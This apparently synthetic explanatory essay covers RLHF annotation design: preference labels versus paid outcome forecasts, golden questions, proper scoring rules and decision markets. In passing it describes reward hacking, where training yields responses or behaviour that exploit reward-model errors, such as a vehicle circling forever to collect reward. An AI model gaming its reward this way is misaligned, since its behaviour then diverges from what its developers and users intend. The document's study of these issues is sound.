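# Training AI on annotators' outcome predictions rather than their stated preferences

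## What raters are asked and how their answers train a model

Companies train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human judgements of their responses, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters, or annotators, compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they favour, and further training pushes the assistant towards responses that the second model rates highly. Many raters are contractors, and another AI model can do the comparing instead. Raters nearly always answer some form of the question "which response do you prefer?"

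Raters answer that question by reporting their own opinion, so no later event can show the answer to be wrong. Developers can instead ask raters to predict what will happen once somebody uses the response, or how other raters will judge it. These predictions can turn out right or wrong, so the developer can score them and pay for accuracy. Whether predictions make better training data than preferences is an open question, and much of the evidence comes from economics and paid online crowd work rather than from training AI models.

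### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. For a task such as cleaning a table, nobody knows quite how to define that reward. A person could supply it by hand, but training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone can watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and fitted a neural network to the answers. The network then supplied the reward, so the contractors had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

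Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and called the result InstructGPT. Textbooks still teach their procedure as the standard one:

1. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written, then had the model generate several responses to each prompt.
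2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison is a preference label, a statement that one response is better than another.
3. The team fitted a reward model to the labels. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its responses earned higher numbers.

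Step 3 needs a rule that ties the numbers to the choices. The rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. Suppose the reward model gives A 1.2 and B 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 69%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of one player's chance of beating the other.

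Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise its average loss over all the labels. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so worse predictions are penalised more. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. RLHF therefore already involves prediction, but the reward model makes the predictions, and they are about what a rater will choose.

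Under this formula, the labels determine only differences between rewards, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Adding 100 to both rewards, for example, changes no probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists another weakness of pairwise labels, which is that they can hide how strongly the rater feels. A rater who finds A barely better and a rater who finds B disastrous both choose A. The reward model can infer strength only from how consistently raters choose the same response, so a slight advantage that every rater notices produces a large gap in reward.

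Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Pooling conflicting labels means choosing a rule for whose view counts, and Rawat argues that most pipelines adopt such a rule without stating it.

Step 4 can go wrong because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to the labeled ones it was trained on. Without a safeguard, training tends to produce responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the language model's response probabilities moved away from those it had before reinforcement learning. This is called a KL penalty because the distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion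 parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Developers have since changed this method in two ways, neither of which alters the question raters answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places DPO in the same family as the original method. In production, developers also repeat the whole cycle with fresh labels instead of running it once.

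### Three questions about two patches

Suppose an invoicing program crashes whenever a customer has no postal address, and a coding assistant writes two patches. Patch A adds three lines that skip the missing address. Patch B rewrites the function that loads addresses. A rater who is a programmer reads both and answers three questions.

- Which patch is better? Patch B, because it removes the cause of the crash.
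- If the project adopts the patch, how likely is it to remain unreverted after 30 days? The rater gives patch A 90% and patch B 80%, because bigger changes more often break something else and force the project to undo them.
- What share of other raters will choose patch A? About 65%, because a short patch is easy to follow.

These answers are consistent. However, the preference favours patch B, while the forecast and the guess about other raters favour patch A. Developers who train on different questions will therefore get different assistants.

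Step 3 can use the preference unchanged, though its meaning is uncertain. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three jobs that a rater might be doing: extending the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, giving evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as a representative of the public. A rater asked only "which do you prefer?" has to guess which job is meant. If the job is to exercise authority, there is no correct answer, so the rater's answers can't be scored for accuracy.

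A preference may also contain a forecast. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it will continue, and that their preference can reverse when they expect the continuation to go badly. The programmer above liked patch B partly because they expected it to prevent later crashes. That expectation influenced the label, but nobody can recover it from the label or check it.

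The people who built RLHF tended to discourage this sort of guessing. Christiano and colleagues told the contractors who rated clips of robots and games to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether a response was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. This counts somewhat against outcome forecasts, but InstructGPT's raters had unusually little information, since many of their prompts came from customers trying out the model on a test page rather than from a finished product.

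The 90% and 80% are outcome forecasts, meaning probabilities that a stated, checkable event will follow from a response. They can be checked against the project's version history without consulting a rater. A project normally adopts only one of two rival patches, so the forecast for the other can't be checked. For code that projects do adopt, checking is practical on a large scale. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 accepted changes in 215 open-source projects, and found that projects did not modify AI agents' code sooner than human code. The study tracked edits to lines rather than reversals of whole patches, but version history records both.

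Someone still has to choose which event raters predict and over what period. Thirty days is only one option, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) lists published studies with windows from three days to at least five months. It also reports an earlier comparison in which agents' code failed to survive at about the same rate as human code (a ratio of 1.11, not statistically significant) but needed corrective maintenance at 1.49 times the rate. Raters who forecast only survival would not warn the developer about the extra maintenance.

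The guess about other raters is also a prediction, but it predicts their answers rather than an outcome. Coyne similarly distinguishes evidence about a fact, such as whether a response is true, from evidence about what a community believes, such as whether most people would find it offensive. Agreement among raters is reassuring when the question is about a fact, but if it is about a community's opinions, the developer needs to measure how those opinions vary, and filtering out dissenting raters distorts that measurement.

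A prediction about other raters can be checked as soon as they finish, perhaps the same afternoon, whereas it takes a month to learn what happened to a patch. But the other raters' answers add no information from outside the group. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a prediction that 65% of them will prefer patch A corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, in A's favour. The reward model would learn roughly the same gap if the developer collected the other raters' preferences directly. If programmers as a group overrate short patches, 65% is still the correct answer, and training on it would pass on to the assistant a mistake that the version history could expose.

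### Turning a forecast into a reward

A forecast is not yet a reward. To make it one, the developer attaches a value to each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results:

r(response) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the response) × value(outcome)

Suppose the developer cares only about whether the patch survives 30 days and gives survival 10 points. Patch A earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and patch B earns 8. Now suppose the developer also cares about whether a user reports the same crash again within the month. The rater predicts a 30% chance of that for patch A, which hides the problem, and 10% for patch B. Which patch scores higher now depends on how bad the developer thinks a repeat report is.

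| Value of survival | Value of a repeat report | Reward for patch A | Reward for patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | −5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | −10 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The rater's probabilities are the same in every row, but the ranking reverses because the developer values a repeat report differently. More accurate forecasts could not have settled how to value one. This method moves the value judgement from the rater to whoever lists the outcomes and assigns their values.

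The rest of the pipeline needs little change. The developer fits a model to the raters' forecasts so it can predict probabilities for new responses, then computes the weighted sum and trains against it as in step 4. A one-point gap between two responses now represents one point of value to the developer, whereas a Bradley–Terry gap only measures how lopsided the raters' choices are. The scores can therefore reflect how much better one response is than another, but the size of that difference depends on the values the developer assigned to the outcomes.

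Social media feeds already use this calculation, with machine predictions in place of raters' forecasts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by Arvind Narayanan, explains the ranking formula Twitter published in 2023. Models estimate the probability that a user will like, repost or reply to a tweet. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, and tweets with higher totals rank higher in the feed. The company kept the weights apart from the main code because it adjusts them often, and it had already changed the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a later release of the platform's code still sums weighted probabilities and gives negative weights to signals that a user would reject a post. Even with more accurate predictions, the company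 would still have to decide how many likes should offset one block.

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system of government based on this division of labour, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, because markets cannot, and betting markets would estimate which policies raise it. Expected utility theory, which underlies the weighted sum, does not specify which preferences are acceptable either, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) stresses.

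The list is hard to write. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a paper on paying forecasters, calls the need to establish preferences over all outcomes a famously difficult part of aligning AI with human values. If the list omits readability, training will favour an unreadable patch that happens to survive, whereas a rater who states a preference can mark it down even if nobody thought of readability in advance. However, people can inspect and dispute a written list, which they can't do with the weighing inside a rater's head.

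Researchers hold four positions on how to collect raters' judgments. The first is to keep asking raters which response they prefer, because they can weigh considerations that no list of outcomes contains. The second is to ask raters to forecast outcomes and pay them under a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability they believe. The third, peer prediction, doesn't use outcomes and pays each rater according to how their report relates to other raters' reports. The fourth, hindsight feedback, asks raters to rate a response only after they have seen its real or simulated consequences, so they don't have to forecast them.

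## The case for stated preferences

Preference labels are cheap to collect, and developers can train on them the same day they collect them. They don't have to agree on a list of outcomes first, or wait a month for an outcome as they would with the two patches.

Annotators can also state preferences on matters that no later event could settle. In *StoryAlign* (2026), a project that trains reward models to judge fiction, English students scored several continuations of the same premise. It is hard to name an event that would prove one continuation better than another. Sales would partly reflect marketing, and most of the stories a chatbot writes are never sold. It is also hard to name an event that would show whether a condolence message is too breezy. Coyne quotes Anthropic researchers as saying that RLHF suits intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate."

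Defenders of stated preferences also argue that asking people which response they prefer can let the public make some of the moral choices. With outcome forecasts, the developer usually makes those choices by assigning values to the outcomes. Coyne compares a randomly chosen, representative group of raters to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. This works only if the raters represent the public and the developer agrees to follow them. The InstructGPT team did not aim to meet either condition. It tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, and it said openly that it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences.

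Some raters also know more than any contractor could. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally asks a user which of two responses is better. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions.

The obvious weakness of stated preferences is that raters can be careless, and labels picked at random look like anyone else's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Defenders of preference labels have several ways to improve them without changing the question raters are asked.

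### Golden questions

A golden question is a comparison whose answer the developer already knows, mixed in among ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, worked out what happens when a rater's bonus depends on such questions. They used a principal–agent model, the standard economic description of an employer who can't observe how hard somebody works. In the simplest version, the rater judges a share θ of the comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The contract then works as follows:

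1. The employer promises a base wage, plus a bonus for passing a test.
2. The rater, knowing this, chooses the θ that best balances expected pay against effort.
3. The employer estimates θ from the rater's answers to the golden questions.
4. If the estimate is high enough, the employer pays the bonus.

Suppose a rater must answer two golden questions correctly to earn a bonus. A rater who tosses a coin for each answer will earn it one time in four, while one who reads carefully will earn it almost every time. Reading carefully therefore raises the rater's expected earnings by about three quarters of the bonus, and a rater who doesn't mind risk will do it if that increase is worth more to them than the extra effort. Because the golden questions look like all the others, the rater has to read everything carefully to be sure of the bonus.

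Adding golden questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If a rater's effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. But once good work almost always earns the bonus, a rater can ease off until they are only just above the threshold, where luck matters again. The variance in whether they get the bonus then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

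To find them, they select the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they checked, the model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

They then ran an experiment with 90 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of responses, mostly to risky requests such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and picked the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions. For 45 people, these looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by answering both golden questions correctly.

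| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven: raters who got both right | Accuracy on the other seven: raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Has an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better than the version with instructions did, but the gap was only 4.1 points wider, which is less than a third of one question out of seven. The version with instructions was also slightly unfair. In one published pair, the added line told people to select a response explaining how to make an ex-partner feel bad, so anyone who chose the safer response failed.

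More importantly, the researchers offered both groups the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone work harder. It shows only that people who pass golden questions tend to do better on similar questions.

Those similar questions were easy too. The researchers needed clear answers to measure accuracy, so they picked questions where a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 90%. Any golden question has the same limitation. If a developer slips a patch that doesn't compile into a batch of code comparisons, a rater who rejects it has evidently looked at the code, but may still miss, in another comparison, that patch A hides the invoicing bug while patch B removes it. Golden questions therefore measure effort and basic competence, but reveal little about judgement on hard comparisons.

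Raters could also pass the golden questions by asking an AI. A reward model was more than 99.99% confident about both of those in the experiment, so a rater who copied a good model's answers would very probably have earned the bonus. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses a related case, in which raters review labels suggested by an AI. The payment needed to keep them checking is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. Suppose raters earn a reward only when they catch a mistake. If the AI errs once in 100 items, the reward must be at least 100 times the cost of checking one item, and if it errs once in 1,000, at least 1,000 times.

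### Checking raters against themselves

A more traditional approach is to have an expert relabel a sample of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues show why this works badly for preferences. If people split 60 to 40 on a comparison, two careful people will agree on it 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while an expert and someone who answers at random will agree 50% of the time. The expert would therefore need a great many such comparisons to tell a careful rater from a careless one. If people split 95 to 5, careful people will agree 90.5% of the time, so the expert would need far fewer.

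On three of the four datasets examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to reach a reasonable error rate, even under optimistic assumptions. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, an employer who can afford that much checking could hire the experts to do the labeling instead.

Their alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice. A careful rater should usually give the same answer both times, whatever that answer is:

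P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

θ is again the share of comparisons the rater judges carefully, and δ allows for careful people sometimes changing their minds. If δ is 0.02, a rater who judges every comparison carefully matches their earlier answer 99% of the time, one who judges half of them carefully 74.5%, and one who always answers at random 50%. The formula doesn't depend on how divided people are, which is why this check has an advantage on divisive comparisons. In practice the advantage may be smaller, because people probably change their minds more often on close calls.

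The check also misses some careless raters, because the model treats carelessness as random answering. A rater who always picks the longer response would pass perfectly without reading either one.

The same researchers compared bonuses with linear pay, under which a rater's earnings rise steadily with the share of checks they pass. Under either contract, the employer does worse than if it could observe effort directly, because raters dislike risk and want compensation for it. With n checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay, the fastest rate any contract can achieve, and in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 25% of its original size under linear pay and about 44% under a bonus. The researchers based these results on proofs and simulations and did not test either contract on paid raters.

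### Training raters to fit the formula

Even careful raters can give a reward model misleading data if they judge by a different rule from the one its training formula assumes. Developers usually respond by changing the formula, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how raters judge. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple grid game. The vehicle loses one point for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values in advance, so the researchers could calculate which clip was better under each rule.

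The first rule, partial return, adds up the points earned during the clip. Christiano and colleagues assumed this rule, and it is still the most common. The second, regret, measures how many points the vehicle lost by not making the best possible decisions, including points it could have earned after the clip ended. Suppose one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the destination, and another drives straight towards the destination. Partial return favours the first vehicle, while regret favours the second.

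The researchers tried several ways of moving participants towards each rule. The table shows how often each rule correctly predicted participants' choices, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| What the researchers did | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score under the rule | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
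| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first row comes from about 40 people per group, and the others from only nine or ten. Displaying scores isn't practical in real training because it requires already knowing the true reward. Teaching is practical, but training people in regret had no effect on their choices in a new game, perhaps because calculating it tired them.

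Rewording the question is the easiest intervention. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people's answers towards partial return, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move them towards regret. The control groups' answers already followed regret more closely than partial return, which fits the idea that people judge unfinished behaviour partly by how they expect it to continue.

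A closer fit did not always produce a better reward model. After participants learned partial return, the reward fitted to their answers often failed to produce good driving. Part of the problem was the choice of clips. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, which is harmless for two chat responses but not for clips with several steps. Adding two points per step to a pair of three-step clips adds six points to each, so the labels stay the same. But the vehicle then earns a point for every move instead of losing one, and it gets the most reward by driving around forever without delivering anything.

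Comparisons can expose this error if one clip ends early, but the randomly generated clips included too few such pairs. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, the learned rewards improved.

This method matters most for AI agents that work through many steps. Developers mostly train chat models on single responses, where the rules differ little.

### Discounting careless raters

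Developers neither pay nor train ordinary users, and they can't plant golden questions among prompts that users write themselves. Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users pick the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user who is attentive a share θ of the time picks it with this probability:

P(picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + θ(μ − 1/2)

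In a test with one pair of models, μ was 0.74, so over 50 comparisons a fully attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until both estimates settle. The developer then drops the labels of the least attentive users.

Cai and Li tested the effect of filtering out less attentive users in a simulation of 400 users with 50 comparisons each, where a reward model made the choices an attentive user would make. They trained one model on all the labels and another on the labels of the most attentive 80% of users. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points, for example from 58% to 64%. Filtering did not help when the same model wrote both responses, because attentive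 and careless users then behave alike.

Other methods reduce the influence of doubtful labels instead of dropping them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison by the probability that the recorded answer matches the rater's true preference. A label with weight 1 counts fully, one with weight 1/2 has no effect, and one with weight 0 counts as the opposite preference. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimate each rater's reliability together with what people prefer.

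All these methods measure reliability by how well labels fit a pattern in the rest of the data or an assumption about which model is better. They can reduce random noise, but they can't correct a mistake that most raters share, such as favoring flattery. They may also discard reasonable minority views. Cai and Li's algorithm can't distinguish a user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers from one who clicks at random.

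### Unstable answers to moral questions

Defenders of stated preferences rely on them for moral questions because no event can settle such questions, but people's answers to them are also the least stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research. In one classic study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. People also choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference labels probably work well when one response is clearly better, but on questions of value, many raters have no settled view and make one up on the spot.

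In an analysis of two preference datasets, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A routine data-cleaning decision could therefore change what a model learns to treat as harmful.

Golden questions, which test raters against known answers, are a poor remedy here because raters who represent the public have no correct answer to match. Coyne also advises against checking such raters by how well they agree with one another. Showing a rater the same question twice avoids this problem because it compares raters only with themselves. The developer must still decide what to do with people who change their answers. Some have no view, but others may be torn, and Ghafouri and colleagues would keep the answers of those who are torn at a reduced weight. Someone who picks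 response A 75% of the time may have a real but weak preference for it.

Forecasts don't solve this problem, since many moral questions have no outcome to forecast. They are a more serious alternative to preferences for questions like which of the two patches is better, where later events can show that a rater was wrong.

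## The case for paying raters to forecast outcomes

A developer who asks raters to forecast an event can pay them according to what happens. Unlike a golden question, an outcome can settle something nobody could have known in advance, such as whether a tidy patch will break another part of the program. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways to pay for reports that the buyer can't check. Lehmann recommends none of them if the truth is available, because under a payment based on the truth, a rater's best report doesn't depend on what other raters say.

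A poorly chosen payment formula can reward raters for exaggerating. Suppose the developer records survival as 1 and reversal as 0, and pays $1 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A rater who believes a patch has a 70% chance of surviving expects to earn 58 cents by forecasting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 70 cents by forecasting 100%. Raters would maximize their expected pay by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%, so the developer would train on forecasts that overstate their confidence.

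### The Brier and logarithmic rules

Squaring the distance fixes this. If q is the reported probability and y is the outcome, the Brier rule, also called the quadratic rule, is:

payment = 1 − (y − q)²

To see why honesty is best, let p be the probability the rater actually believes. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the patch survives, which the rater thinks has probability p, and q² if it doesn't. The rater therefore expects:

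squared error = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

payment = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The probability the rater reports, q, doesn't affect p(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the rater is. It affects only (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The rater therefore expects to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe, p, whatever it is.

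The logarithmic rule pays a + b × ln(p), where p is the probability the rater gave to the outcome that occurred and b is positive. The table compares the two rules for a rater who believes an outcome is 70% likely, with a = 0 and b = 1 in the last column.

| Report | Brier payment if the patch survives | Brier payment if it doesn't | Expected Brier payment | Expected logarithmic payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
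| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning forecasters earn the most on average only by reporting honestly. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) explains why the word "strictly" matters. Paying every forecaster a flat $5 is proper, since no lie earns more than the truth, but it gives them no reason to be accurate.

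RLHF already uses the logarithmic rule, because the loss for fitting a reward model is this payment with the sign reversed. The rule is less suitable for people than for software, because a rater who called a patch certain to survive would owe an infinite amount if it didn't. A developer paying people would therefore normally choose the Brier rule or limit how extreme a forecast can be.

### Honesty is cheap, and so is laziness

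The proof also shows that the incentive to report honestly is weak when a report is already close to the rater's true belief. Misreporting lowers the expected payment by (q − p)², so a rater who can earn up to $1 per patch loses only one cent on average by rounding 70% up to 80%.

Careful reading may add just as little to a rater's pay. Suppose 80% of all patches survive, and ten minutes of reading lets a rater tell whether a patch belongs to the safer half, of which 90% survive, or the riskier half, of which 70% survive. A rater who always answers 80% without reading earns an average of 84 cents per patch. Reading raises this to 85 cents. To make those ten minutes worth $5, the developer would have to multiply the payments by 500. The developer could recover most of the money by subtracting a fixed fee, which wouldn't change the incentive, but then raters would sometimes owe the developer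 money.

Other proper rules reward effort better. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses the V-shaped rule, which bases the score only on the outcome and whether the forecast is above or below the usual rate. A correct report on the rarer side earns the most. In the example, a rater who reports the usual 80% can expect to earn 50 cents. Calling a patch safer than usual earns 62.5 cents if it survives and nothing if it doesn't, while calling it riskier earns $1 if the project reverts it and 37.5 cents otherwise. Under this rule, ten minutes of reading raises expected earnings from 50 cents to just over 56, about six times the gain under the Brier rule. However, raters no longer have an incentive to report exact probabilities, which the developer needs for the weighted sum of outcomes.

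Luck also makes it slow to identify raters who read carefully. The careful rater in the example beats the one who always says 80% by an average of 0.01 per patch under the Brier rule, but the gap varies by about 0.08 from patch to patch. The developer would need about 240 resolved patches for the average gap to be twice its standard error.

Developers who want honest forecasts should pay each rater for their own score rather than give one large bonus to the top scorer. Thilagar, Chen and Karger (2025) explain why a single bonus removes the scoring rule's incentive to report honestly. Weaker forecasters often win by chance, and a rater who needs to come first can gain by misreporting. If a patch has a 70% chance of working and nine raters say so, a tenth who says 100% will beat them all seven times in ten, despite having a lower expected score.

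### Checking only a sample

Some outcomes are expensive to check. A specialist might need an hour to work out whether a chatbot's medical answer was right. The developer can have the specialist check one answer in 20, chosen at random, and pay raters only for their forecasts about those. This divides the expected payment for every possible forecast by 20, so the forecast that paid best before still pays best. Multiplying the payments by 20 restores the full incentive.

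Lehmann gives the example of forecasting whether ten scientific studies will replicate. Even if researchers will repeat only one, forecasters can have a reason to be honest about all ten, as long as each study has some chance of being chosen. The developer can therefore include questions nobody has answered and pay to find the answers to a few of them later.

The sample must not depend on the forecasts. If the developer checks only forecasts above 90%, a rater can escape scrutiny by saying 89%.

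### Raters who dislike risk

The proof assumes that raters care only about their average earnings. In the table, an honest report of 70% earns either 91 cents or 51 cents, while a report of 50% earns 75 cents for certain. A cautious rater might give up four cents of expected pay for that certainty, or report a figure between 50% and 70%. Paying for a small random sample makes earnings more variable, so cautious raters have more reason to misreport.

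Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, solve the problem by paying in chances to win a prize. With squared error, their method works like this:

1. The rater reports a probability.
2. Once the outcome is known, the developer calculates the squared error.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The rater wins a fixed prize if the error is smaller than the number, and a smaller prize or nothing if it isn't.

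A rater whose report has a squared error of 0.09 wins the larger amount 91% of the time. The expected payments in the table become chances of winning: 79% for an honest report, 75% for reporting 50%, and 70% for reporting 100%. Since only two amounts are possible, raters who avoid risk and raters who seek it both want the best chance of the larger one, which they get by reporting honestly. In Hossain and Okui's own experiments, reports came closer to the true probability under this rule than under the quadratic rule.

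### When the forecast decides what gets tried

Random checks work because a rater's forecast doesn't affect whether anyone checks it. When two patches compete, the forecasts often do affect which one gets checked, because the project will probably adopt the patch with the better forecast and leave the other untried.

Suppose that, for a harder bug, the rater believes patch A has a 50% chance of surviving and patch B has a 10% chance. Under the Brier rule, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.75 if the project adopts A and 0.91 if it adopts B. If the rater reports both beliefs honestly, the project adopts A. But if the rater reports only 5% for A, the project adopts B, and the rater's expected score rises to 0.91. The lie doesn't lower the score because A is never tried, so the forecast for it is never scored. The project ends up with a patch that will probably fail, and the rater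 expects to earn more because B's outcome is easier to predict.

Sharing the decision among many raters weakens this temptation but doesn't remove it. If the rater misstates A's forecast by 0.05 and the project adopts A anyway, the rater loses 0.0025. If the project adopts B instead, the rater gains 0.16. The rater therefore gains on average by lying if the lie raises B's chance of adoption by as little as two percentage points.

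Economists and computer scientists know this problem from decision markets, in which people bet on the effects of each option before a decision maker chooses one. Hanson proposed such markets in 1999, with bets on rejected options cancelled. Othman and Sandholm first formalised the problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for every forecaster in such a market.

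An example from Chen and colleagues shows the flaw. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the market pays forecasters for improving on the previous forecast. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of turning a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. One forecaster knows that solar's chance is only one third and agrees with the market about wind. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the forecaster also claims that wind has no chance of turning a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

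In an earlier paper, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a repair. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being tried, and divides the forecaster's score by that chance:

payment = score on the option tried ÷ probability of trying it

Suppose the project adopts the patch with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other patch 10% of the time. An honest rater expects:

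0.9 × (0.75 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91 ÷ 0.1) = 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66

The probabilities cancel, so the rater no longer gains by changing which patch the project favours. Giving A only 5% now costs 0.45², or about 0.20, because the project might still try A and the rater would then be penalised heavily for lying. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that raters don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being tried. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same kind of rule to train simulated agents.

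Under this repair, one time in ten the project has to adopt the patch it expects to be worse, and it then multiplies the rater's payment by ten. Lowering the chance to one in 100 would mean adopting fewer bad patches, but multiplying the payment by 100 each time. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) lists both erratic rewards and large worst-case losses among the drawbacks of this approach. The developer can cap payments by shrinking them all, but if a rater can earn at most $1 when the project tries the unlikely patch, they can earn at most about 11 cents when it tries the likely one.

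Chen and colleagues also proved that if an option has no chance of being tried, no payment formula can make honest forecasts about it strictly the best strategy for raters. This hardly matters for harmless chat responses, because the developer can show each of two responses to half the users and observe both outcomes. But it is a serious problem for dangerous responses, because no responsible developer would give a user instructions for making a weapon, even one time in 1,000, to keep raters honest.

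A developer can avoid random choice by asking the rater only which option is better. Chen and colleagues (2014) show that a decision maker can pay a single expert to recommend an option and always follow the advice. If the rater earns $1 when the adopted patch survives, recommending A is worth an expected 50 cents and recommending B is worth 10 cents, so the rater recommends A. The developer learns which patch is better but not by how much. The recommendation is in effect a preference label with a bonus that depends on the outcome, and a developer could use it in the usual training procedure without other changes.

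### Waiting for the outcome

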